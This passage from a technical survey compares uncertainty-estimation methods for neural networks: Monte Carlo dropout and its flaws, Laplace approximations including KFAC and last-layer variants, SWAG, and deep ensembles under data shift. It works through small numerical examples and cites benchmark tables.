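$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 2\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 0)^2 .$$

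The weight affects only the first term, and $\theta = 1$ minimises it. The passes then give 2 and 0 equally often, so the average prediction is 1, half the true value, and the variance is 1. This variance does not depend on the number of points $n$. With unit noise and a flat prior, the exact posterior variance is $1/n$, so after 100 points the exact standard deviation is 0.1, while the dropout standard deviation is still 1.

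Real networks have many units, and training can spread the prediction across them. With 100 identical units in this example, the variance falls to about 0.04. This variance is the same for one data point as for a million, because it depends on the number of units and the dropout rate.

Foong and colleagues note that the lemma holds the weight decay fixed, whereas the variational derivation with a fixed prior requires it to shrink as the dataset grows. But applying the correct rule to the one-weight example makes the problem worse. With a standard Gaussian prior, the prediction on passes that keep the weight is $2n/(n+1)$, and the variance is $n^2/(n+1)^2$. The variance rises from 0.25 after one point towards 1, because the prior's pull towards zero weakens and the gap between the kept and dropped predictions widens.

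### Learning the dropout rate

A more substantial reply is to learn the keep probability from the data along with the weights. Gal's doctoral thesis analyses this case in a chapter called *Deep Insights*. For Bayesian linear regression, it solves the dropout objective exactly, apart from the KL approximation described above. It proves that the best keep probability tends to 1 as the amount of data grows without limit, so the spread vanishes, as it should.

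Gradient descent cannot directly adjust a neural network's dropout rate, because a mask of zeros and ones does not vary smoothly with the rate. *Concrete Dropout* replaces each mask value with a continuous approximation. This allows automatic tuning in large models, where a search over dropout rates would take too much computation. The paper also reports better-calibrated uncertainty.

The formulas in *Deep Insights* allow a check on the one-weight example. The objective contains a bonus for randomness in the mask, the entropy of the keep probability, and a term for the fit that grows with $n$. The best keep probability is

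$$k^* = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2n^2/(n+1)}} .$$

| Data points | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance, $k = 0.5$ | Learned keep probability | Dropout variance, learned $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.9998 | 0.0007 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.99999999 | 0.00000004 |

Learning the dropout rate makes the variance shrink as data accumulate, but too quickly. The exact variance falls in proportion to $1/(n+1)$, while the learned dropout variance falls exponentially, so after ten points the model is almost certain when its standard deviation should be 0.3. Osband and colleagues had warned that concrete dropout improves the approximation in the limit but has no guarantee on its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference.

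In wide networks the learned rate can err in the opposite direction. The entropy bonus grows with the number of units and pushes large models towards a dropout probability of 0.5. *Deep Insights* compared fixed dropout rates in networks with four layers of 1,024 units. At an assumed noise precision of 20 or 50, the rates with a better lower bound also had a better test log-likelihood. At a precision of 10, a dropout rate of 0.5 had a better bound than no dropout but a worse test log-likelihood. With 50 million data points, the two measures agreed again. A learned rate partly reflects the size of the network and the assumed noise, so users should check it on held-out data.

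### Gaps between clusters

Foong and colleagues proved a limit on the uncertainty that independent Gaussians can express between clusters of data, and a stricter limit holds for dropout. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no dropout on the inputs, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input. Between any two points, the variance therefore never exceeds the larger of its values at those points, wherever the origin lies. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 between them.

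As with independent Gaussians, a second hidden layer removes this restriction in principle, provided that the inputs are not dropped. Foong and colleagues show that if the inputs are dropped, then at any depth the variance cannot be small at both of two points whose average predictions differ substantially. For example, with a single input and a keep probability of 0.9, one pass in ten replaces the input with zero. Those passes give the same output at both points, so the output must be far from the average at at least one of them. This result is awkward for the variational argument, which assumes dropout on the inputs too.

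The extra flexibility of deeper networks did not help in practice. On the two-cluster problem, dropout networks with one to ten hidden layers were often overconfident between the clusters by a factor of about ten, compared with exact inference in the infinite-width limit, and somewhat underconfident at the data. In the active-learning test on naval propulsion data, choosing points by dropout variance gave an error of 0.69 with one hidden layer, against 0.22 for random choice. With two to four layers the results were close to random, with the largest improvement, about 10%, at three layers. Foong and colleagues found that dropout failed because its variance did not fall in clusters it had already sampled heavily, which confirms Osband's objection on a real dataset.

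### Whether the objective is well defined

The second step of the derivation uses narrow Gaussians, whose KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior grows without limit as their standard deviation $\sigma$ approaches zero. Shrinking a weight's $\sigma$ to $10^{-33}$ adds about 75 nats. This does not affect training, because the added term does not depend on $m$. But it makes the value of the lower bound depend on an arbitrary choice of $\sigma$, which matters to anyone using the bound to compare models or set the prior.

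In *Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) treat this as a flaw in the variational framework, which Ghahramani co-proposed. They also criticise a variant that multiplies units by Gaussian noise, because its prior has infinite total probability and the resulting posterior may not be a proper distribution. For ordinary dropout, they offer an alternative measure, the quasi-KL divergence, which is the limit of the narrow-Gaussian construction. It gives the training objective a definite meaning, but it is not a KL divergence to the posterior.

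Le Folgoc and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, also object to the shape of the dropout distribution. Gal and Ghahramani had presented its many peaks as a sign of flexibility, but Le Folgoc and colleagues attribute them to the masks. The one-weight example supports this, since the exact posterior has a single peak near 2, while the dropout distribution has a second peak at 0 whatever the data.

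### Eye screening and other applications

The spread may still be useful in practice, and medical screening is a natural test. A program that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, can pass uncertain cases to a doctor. A 2017 post on the statistics blog Live Free or Dichotomize, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, summarised an early study of this kind and concluded that dropout uncertainty works well in complex diagnostic models.

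Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a benchmark for selective prediction, in which the network decides whether a photograph shows disease that needs attention and refers its most uncertain cases. Suppose it misclassifies 100 of 1,000 photographs. Referring 200 at random leaves about 80 errors among the remaining 800, so the error rate stays at about 10%. If the 200 most uncertain photographs include 60 of the errors, referring them leaves 40 errors and halves the error rate to 5%. Band and colleagues (2021) added two kinds of shift, one with test photographs from a different country and the other with more severe disease than any in the training data.

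Only the shifted tests say much about epistemic uncertainty. On familiar photographs, a network can refer well just by recognising blurred or borderline images.

Dropout has had lukewarm results in recent applied comparisons. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*, Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to imitate a formula for turbulent flow and tested them inside and outside the training range. Dropout was the least accurate of four methods, behind a Gaussian process, a deep ensemble and variational inference. However, the stated dropout rate was only 0.1%, and the network had two hidden layers of 20 units. At that rate, about 96% of passes drop no hidden unit, so nearly all passes use the same network. The result is weak evidence about dropout at ordinary rates, but it suggests that the method suits small networks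 poorly, since they have few units to spare.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight techniques, including dropout, for detecting an irregular heart rhythm and estimating blood pressure from the signals of optical pulse sensors like those in smartwatches. The best technique depended on the task, the way of expressing uncertainty, the metric, and whether the metric covered the whole test set or small groups of cases. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg find that the strongest uncertainty estimates come from methods that combine separately trained full networks, whereas dropout reuses a single trained set of weights in every pass.

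## Laplace approximations

Like Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation works on an already trained network, but it derives the spread of the weights from the training loss instead of from random masks. It fits a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. As in Bayes by Backprop, a weight gets a small standard deviation where the loss rises steeply around its value and a large one where the loss is flat. The mathematics goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

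### From curvature to a Gaussian

Write $\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w)$ for the training loss with weight decay, and $w^*$ for the MAP estimate, where this loss is lowest. Close to $w^*$, a second-order expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L}(w) \approx \mathcal{L}(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H\,(w - w^*).$$

The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss. There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. The posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(w)}$, and the exponential of a downward parabola is a Gaussian, so

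$$p(w \mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(w^*, H^{-1}\big).$$

With a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5.

Each training example adds curvature, so the Gaussian narrows as data accumulates, which the dropout distribution does not reliably do. In the one-weight model that showed this problem with dropout, with unit noise and a standard Gaussian prior, the curvature after $n$ points is $n + 1$ and the Laplace variance is $1/(n+1)$. This equals the exact posterior variance because that model's log posterior is quadratic. The approximation can be poor away from $w^*$ for a neural network, whose log posterior is not quadratic.

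Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, note that the fit takes only one extra pass through the training data. It also yields an estimate of the evidence,

$$\log p(D) \approx -\mathcal{L}(w^*) + \tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det H,$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, a review with a software library and a large benchmark, recommend choosing the prior variance that maximises this estimate, since doing so requires no validation data.

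### Affordable approximations to the curvature

For ResNet-18, $H$ has 63 trillion distinct entries, as many as a full covariance matrix, and the computation needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. The exact Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, especially if training stopped short of a minimum, in which case no valid Gaussian exists.

The usual remedy for negative curvature is the **generalised Gauss-Newton matrix** (GGN). For one training example, the second derivative of the negative log-likelihood has two parts:

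$$J^\top \Lambda J \;-\; \sum_c r_c \nabla^2 f_c .$$

Here $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs $f_c$ with respect to the weights, $\Lambda$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs, and $r_c$ is the gap between label and prediction for class $c$. The GGN keeps the first part and drops the second, which requires second derivatives of the whole network. Summing over the examples and adding the prior gives the inverse covariance, which can never have negative curvature:

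$$\Sigma^{-1} = \sum_n J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I .$$

In binary classification, $\Lambda$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. An example with $p = 0.5$ has a weight of 0.25 in the sum, and one with $p = 0.99$ has a weight of about 0.01. If a network is trained until its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 on every training example, the data therefore contribute little curvature, so the width of the Gaussian depends heavily on the prior variance.

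The GGN is still as large as the Hessian, so practitioners simplify it further. A diagonal version ignores all dependence between weights, as mean-field variational inference does. **KFAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) ignores dependence between layers but approximates the dependence within each layer. It builds this approximation from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block would have 69 billion entries, while the two factors together have about 524,000.

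**Last-layer Laplace** is the useful version that takes the least compute. It fits a Gaussian only to the weights of the final linear layer and leaves all earlier weights at their trained values. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, that layer has about 5,000 weights, few enough for a full covariance matrix. The method works with any network that ends in a linear layer, including transformer language models. Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal approximations performed significantly worse than KFAC, and that applying Laplace to only the last layer of a pre-trained network usually worked better than applying it to all layers, which tended to underfit.

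### Predicting with the linearised network

Underfitting hurt the reputation of Laplace approximations for years. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) uses a two-parameter example to show why the obvious way to predict, averaging the outputs of networks drawn from the Gaussian, fails. The data are a step from class 0 to class 1, and the model is $f(x) = 5\tanh(wx + b)$. The exact posterior allows only positive slopes $w$, but the Gaussian is symmetric around its peak and extends to negative slopes. Networks with negative slopes predict the step backwards.

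Immer and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the prediction step. Dropping the second derivatives of the network is exact if the network is linear in its weights, so the GGN describes the posterior of a linearised network,

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, w) = f(x, w^*) + J(x)(w - w^*),$$

and predictions should use the same model. This function is linear in the weights but can still bend with the input $x$. Since a linear function of a Gaussian is Gaussian, the output at $x$ has mean $f(x, w^*)$ and covariance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, without any need to sample weights.

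The change was large on CIFAR-10. Immer and colleagues compared several ways of predicting, all with KFAC Gaussians except in the last row. They scored detection by how well predictive entropy separated SVHN house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Negative log-likelihood | Expected calibration error | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 80.9 | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
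| Sampled weights, full network | 21.7 | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampled weights, full network, narrowed Gaussian | 80.8 | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised network | 81.4 | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |
| Linearised network as a Gaussian process, 3,200 training points | 81.0 | 0.555 | 0.017 | 0.820 |

With the same Gaussian, accuracy was 21.7% in the full network and 81.4% in the linearised one. The linearised network also detected house numbers better than the MAP estimate, though it was slightly worse calibrated on ordinary images. The Gaussian process is the same linearised model, but it is computed from a subset of the training data and avoids the KFAC approximation. Immer and colleagues suspect that this explains its better calibration. They also cite 2019 regression experiments by Foong and others, in which linearised Laplace gave better uncertainty estimates between clusters of data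 than mean-field variational inference.

Linearisation fixes the derivatives in $J(x)$ at their trained values and uses them as the features of a linear model. The Gaussian therefore describes uncertainty about how to weight those features. It does not cover networks that would have learned different features from the same data.

### Turning variance into confidence

For a binary classifier, the linearised network gives a single score, or logit, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The averaged probability is the integral of the sigmoid function over this Gaussian, which has no exact formula. Replacing the sigmoid with a rescaled Gaussian cumulative distribution function, which has nearly the same shape, leads to the approximation

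$$p(y = 1 \mid x, D) \approx \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

With a mean logit of 4, the confidence is 0.98 when the logit variance $s^2$ is 0, 0.97 when it is 1, 0.77 when it is 25 and 0.65 when it is 100. The approximation divides the mean logit by a positive number, so the prediction never crosses 0.5 and the binary classifier's decisions and accuracy stay the same. It can therefore help flag wrong decisions but cannot correct them.

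### Confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues' theorem says that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as almost any input is scaled up. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights of a binary classifier puts a cap on it. The result for the last layer is short enough to derive here. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features entering that layer, and let its weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. Then $m = \mu^\top \phi$ and $s^2 = \phi^\top \Sigma \phi$. The mean is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert\,\lVert\phi\rVert$, and the variance is at least $\lambda_{\min}\lVert\phi\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the Gaussian in its narrowest direction. Inserting both into the confidence formula cancels $\lVert\phi\rVert$:

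$$\text{confidence} \le \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right).$$

Scaling up an input increases the mean and the standard deviation in the same proportion, so their ratio approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues proved a similar bound for a Gaussian over all layers.

The cap can be far above chance. With $\lVert\mu\rVert = 5$, it is 0.69 if $\lambda_{\min}$ is 100 but 0.9997 if $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1. More training data usually shrink $\lambda_{\min}$, which weakens the guarantee. The proof also works for any Gaussian with some variance in every direction, whether or not it resembles the posterior, so the cap doesn't show that the approximation is accurate. In a network without bias terms, confidence rises towards its limit along any line out from the origin, so moving further from the data along that line never makes the classifier less confident.

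Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, address this by adding infinitely many ReLU features to the model as a Gaussian process. The output variance then grows with the cube of the distance from the data, rather than with the square as in a finite network. The standard deviation therefore grows faster than the mean, and confidence falls to chance. The numbers below come from applying the confidence formula to an input with $m = 4$ and $s^2 = 25$ as it moves away from the data.

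| Scaling factor | Single network | Variance grows with the square | Variance grows with the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The extension can be added to a trained network with little extra computation and does not affect predictions near the data. The uncertainty it adds far from the data comes from the model's design, since there are no data there to learn it from.

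To test the cap on confidence, Kristiadi and colleagues trained binary classifiers on pairs of easily confused classes, then ran them on images of random noise scaled by 100. For the CIFAR-10 pair, mean confidence on the noise was 98.9% for the plain network and 50.6% with last-layer Laplace, and the AUROC rose from 0.113 to 0.995. Results were mixed with more than two classes, which the theorem does not cover. With noise scaled by 2,000, last-layer Laplace reached an AUROC of 1.000 on ten-class CIFAR-10, but on MNIST it stayed 99.9% confident and its AUROC was 0.096, far worse than chance. An all-layer KFAC version reached 0.973 on MNIST but took about 50 times as long as the plain network to make predictions.

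These tests also favour the method somewhat, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance to keep confidence high on validation data and low on unscaled random noise. A larger prior variance always lowers confidence, and too large a value makes the network unsure of ordinary inputs as well.

Real images from unfamiliar sources are a harder test than scaled noise. On SVHN house numbers, last-layer Laplace lowered the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence from 62.5% to 45.9%, but the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. Part of the reason is that confidence also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, from 97.1% to 92.8%. The last-layer method is also limited because its variance depends on the input only through the features. If the earlier layers map an airplane to the same features as a cat, both get the same variance.

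### SWAG, a Gaussian from the training path

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) also fits a Gaussian around one solution, but without computing the curvature. Its method, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), continues gradient descent from a trained network at a constant, fairly high learning rate, so the weights keep moving around the solution. SWAG records the weights at regular intervals, typically once per pass through the data, and uses their average as the mean of the Gaussian. Half of the covariance comes from each weight's own variance, and the other half from the last few recorded deviations from the running average, which capture how weights moved together. To predict, SWAG draws about 30 networks from the Gaussian and averages their outputs.

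SWAG is based on a theory that noisy gradient descent behaves like a sampler, but Maddox and colleagues show that the theory's assumptions fail for deep networks. They did find that the loss was flattest in the directions where the weights moved most. They expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in random directions, because the path of the weights covers only a tiny part of the weight space.

On CIFAR-100, SWAG had a test negative log-likelihood of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five, which took about five times as much training as SWAG. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 classified photographs from another dataset, SWAG was also better calibrated than temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a single number fitted on validation data.

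### The record, and the limit of one Gaussian

Daxberger and colleagues compared Laplace with the main alternatives on several sets of images that a CIFAR-10 network had never seen, where lower confidence is better.

| Method | Mean confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network (MAP) | 0.761 | 0.921 |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 0.690 | 0.922 |
| Last-layer Laplace, variant chosen for shifted data | 0.557 | 0.924 |
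| SWAG | 0.681 | 0.913 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.588 | 0.887 |
| Stochastic-gradient sampling | 0.694 | 0.906 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.654 | 0.940 |

Laplace beat variational inference, sampling and SWAG, but its advantage over the plain network was 0.001 to 0.003, less than the spread between runs (0.005), and on MNIST it was slightly behind. Laplace made the network less confident on unfamiliar images without making them easier to tell apart from familiar ones. A user with a fixed confidence threshold would benefit because more unfamiliar images would fall below it, but more familiar ones might too.

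The evidence on calibration is stronger. Laplace had the lowest expected calibration error on ordinary test images and was competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted ones. Daxberger and colleagues also tested five datasets with realistic shifts, such as tumour images from new hospitals and satellite photographs from other regions and years. On these, Laplace was much better calibrated than the plain network and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and ensembles. Because temperature scaling only rescales confidence, matching it is weak evidence that Laplace's gain came from epistemic uncertainty.

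Speed is the method's clearest advantage. Variational inference, sampling and ensembles took two to five times as long as a single network, and SWAG took more than ten times as long to predict, while last-layer Laplace added almost no time.

The main weakness of a Laplace approximation is that its single Gaussian describes the posterior only around one solution. Some of the peaks it misses are redundant, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights gives a different peak but the same function, but others represent different functions. Daxberger and colleagues argue that using a single peak may be less limiting in practice than it seems, because even small changes to the weights can produce varied functions. In the ResNet-18 experiment that Sommer and Rügamer cite against variational inference, sampling also beat Laplace.

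Users can also fit a Gaussian around each of several solutions. Maddox and colleagues did this with three separately trained SWAG models on CIFAR-100, which lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.660 to 0.618, better than an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

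## How Bayesian methods compare with deep ensembles under data shift

SWAG improved when Maddox and colleagues ran it around three solutions instead of one. A deep ensemble also uses several solutions but fits no distribution around any of them. Since about 2019, deep ensembles have been the method Bayesian approximations have to beat, especially on shifted data.

### The recipe

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) presents deep ensembles as a simpler, non-Bayesian alternative to Bayesian networks. Every network trains on the whole dataset, and only the random starting weights and the order of the examples differ. Older ensemble methods trained each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples and gave worse results. The method also requires the loss to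 be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the network predicts the true probabilities. The standard classification loss meets this requirement.

For regression, each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's variance is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \big(\mu_m - \bar\mu\big)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term is the noise that the networks predict and the second is their disagreement. If three networks predict 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.5, the total variance is 0.5 + 0.67 = 1.17.

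Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that using five networks instead of one on ImageNet cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and the negative log-likelihood from 0.959 to 0.809. Using ten lowered them only to 18.7% and 0.789. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose much faster with the number of networks than with the number of dropout passes, and dropout still gave very confident predictions for some of the letters.

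### Why separate random starts disagree more

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested the explanation that networks trained from different starting weights learn different functions, while samples around one solution are variations on the same function. They measured the fraction of images on which two networks predicted different classes. Snapshots from a single training run mostly agreed. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost orthogonal.

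They then sampled around a trained network in four ways: steps in random directions, dropout, a Gaussian with independent weights, and a Gaussian with a few correlated directions. Less accurate networks can disagree more, so Fort and colleagues divided the disagreement by the error rate. For example, if a sampled network has an error rate of 10% and differs from the original on 8% of images, the score is 0.8. At a given accuracy, networks trained from separate starts always scored higher than samples around one solution, and the difference was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. The Gaussians were fitted to the recent path of training, not by variational inference, so the results apply more to the neighbourhood of a solution than to any particular Bayesian method.

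The loss is high along a straight line between two solutions, as accounts of this result often describe, but earlier work had found winding paths of low loss between every pair tried. The functions change considerably along these paths, but even a sampler that can follow one must travel a long way before its predictions differ much.

Ensembles that share weights to save compute tend to lose the benefit of deep ensembles. In BatchEnsemble, members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales it with its own two small vectors. Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2026 finding by Zamyatin and colleagues that the members compute nearly the same function and detect out-of-distribution inputs poorly.

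### The benchmark that set expectations

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference with independent Gaussians, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and ensembles of ten networks. The data covered images, news posts and ad clicks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the study used 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities, which makes 80 shifted test sets per dataset. The table summarises the expected calibration error over those sets.

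| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
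| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | not run |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Calibration got worse under shift for every method. On CIFAR-10, dropout and temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble where calibration error was small, but the ensemble did better on the harder sets. Its upper-quartile calibration error was 0.110, against 0.174 for dropout and 0.288 for the ordinary network. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities under shift than no correction.

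Good calibration did not always mean good predictions. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the ordinary network's median calibration error, but its Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, was slightly worse (0.754 against 0.733). The ensemble scored 0.667.

Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits but the best Brier score once the digits were heavily rotated or shifted sideways. That ranking did not hold on the other datasets, and Ovadia and colleagues could not get the method to work well on ImageNet or on the text network. Dropout overtook the ensemble on the advertising data when random values replaced more than 60% of the categorical entries. The ensemble again did best on a test that mixed DNA sequences from 10 known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. But fewer than 65% of the predictions made there with at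 least 90% confidence were correct, so they are a poor basis for acting without a human check.

Gillis and Trappenberg cite two later results that narrow the ensemble's lead. Rahaman and Thiery found in 2021 that the lead shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Ashukha and colleagues showed in 2020 that common measures on familiar data overstate the lead unless every method gets the same calibration step.

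### Realistic shifts and fine-tuning

Artificial blur is a convenient kind of shift, but few deployed systems encounter shift in that form. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications. One is an image regression task meant to help target humanitarian aid, three are image classification tasks and two are text classification tasks. For all but the regression task, training started from a network pretrained on a related task. The comparison included newer methods, among them IVON, SWAG and last-layer Laplace, and ensembles of each. To distinguish overconfidence from excessive caution, it also used a signed calibration error, in which 80% confidence with 70% accuracy counts as −0.1.

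Combining the two approaches generally worked best. Training a single-solution method from several starts and averaging the results significantly improved both accuracy and calibration. However, ensembles failed for fine-tuning large language models, where variational inference on the last layer had by far the best accuracy and SWAG had the best calibration. Fort and colleagues' account suggests this is because the ensemble members all start from the same pretrained weights instead of separate random ones, so they may all stay near one solution.

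Seligmann and colleagues also found that the supposed shift was not the main problem on a seventh dataset, Camelyon17. Much of the drop in performance there came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using statistics of the data. Better estimates of uncertainty over the weights are not the obvious remedy for that fault.

A climate study more directly supports ensembles as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, McAfee and Barnes (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast the phase of El Niño up to 24 months ahead in simulated climates. Under a warming scenario, disagreement among the networks rose along with forecast error as sea temperatures and winds moved away from the training distribution. The average entropy of the individual networks became less reliable and sometimes moved in an unexpected direction. Performance levelled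 off at roughly 10 to 20 networks. The networks were trained on a single climate model, so it is unclear how well the result transfers to the real ocean.

### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

With weight decay, each member of an ensemble is a local peak of the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that averaging the members is a crude version of the Bayesian model average, using one network from each of several regions of the posterior. On this view, an ensemble can be a better approximation than a carefully fitted Gaussian around one peak, because the networks near a single peak are similar and averaging many of them adds little to using just one.

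The objection, which McAfee and Barnes attribute to D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021) and Wild and colleagues (2023), is that adding members never turns an ensemble into the posterior. Every member sits at a peak of the posterior, so the ensemble misses the spread around the peaks. In the one-weight model that exposed the problem with dropout, the loss has a single lowest point, and every fully trained member ends up there. After ten data points the exact posterior variance is 0.09, while the ensemble's variance is zero for any number of members. Ensembles of real networks have nonzero variance only because the networks' loss has many low points. Even then, a solution's weight in the average depends on how often training finds it, which need not match its posterior probability.

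Gillis and Trappenberg describe anchored ensembles, a variant that Pearce and colleagues proposed in 2020. Weight decay pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero, which brings the ensemble closer to posterior inference than a plain one. But according to McAfee and Barnes, studies by D'Angelo and Fortuin and by Wild and colleagues found that even ensembles with a theoretical guarantee of convergence did not beat plain ones.

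Whether deep ensembles count as Bayesian changes what Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark shows. If they do, their success supports averaging over the posterior, and variational inference and dropout did worse because they cover too little of it. Otherwise, a simple non-Bayesian method beat the Bayesian ones at the task that was supposed to justify them. Seligmann and colleagues compared methods' predictions on CIFAR-10 with those from near-exact posterior samples, and found that modern single-solution methods came closer than deep ensembles did.

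The success of ensembles is evidence for averaging over functions that really differ, but much weaker evidence that the Gaussian prior or Bayes' rule produces the right amount of disagreement between them. Calling ensembles Bayesian is harmless when it describes the averaging step, but misleading when it leads a user to take the spread of five networks for the belief that follows from a stated prior.

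### One larger network instead of several

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, question whether ensembles benefit from disagreement among their members at all. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as $U = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$, which is zero when the prediction is certain. The ensemble's uncertainty is then exactly the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them. If one network predicts 0.9/0.1 and another 0.1/0.9, each has an uncertainty of 0.18 and the variance is 0.32, so the averaged 50/50 prediction has an uncertainty of 0.5.

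If disagreement between networks helps identify unfamiliar inputs beyond what their individual uncertainty shows, it should be higher on shifted inputs than on unshifted inputs with the same individual uncertainty. Abe and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. The shifted images were either newly collected images of the same classes or artificially corrupted photographs. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, as earlier work had found, but among inputs with the same average individual uncertainty, the difference fell to a few percentage points or was not statistically significant.

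In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network with about the same overall performance improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. Across many models, the relationship between performance on ordinary data and performance on shifted data was the same for ensembles as for single networks. In practice, then, a suitably chosen larger network can replace the ensemble.

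In a similar earlier experiment, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium and heavy shift. The two results differ but are compatible, because Abe and colleagues matched the large network to the ensemble's performance. Ovadia and colleagues only widened theirs, which doesn't guarantee better performance. Doubling the filters gives roughly four times as many weights, still far fewer than ten separate networks have.

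The shifted images in Abe and colleagues' main analysis also kept the original classes, so their result is weaker evidence about inputs that belong to no known class. The El Niño study is a partial counterexample, because disagreement between networks detected a shift that the entropy of individual networks largely missed. One possible reason is that photographs have nearly unambiguous labels, so a single network's uncertainty mostly reflects difficulty or unfamiliarity. The El Niño phase two years ahead is hard to predict even in familiar conditions, and that noise may dominate the individual entropies.

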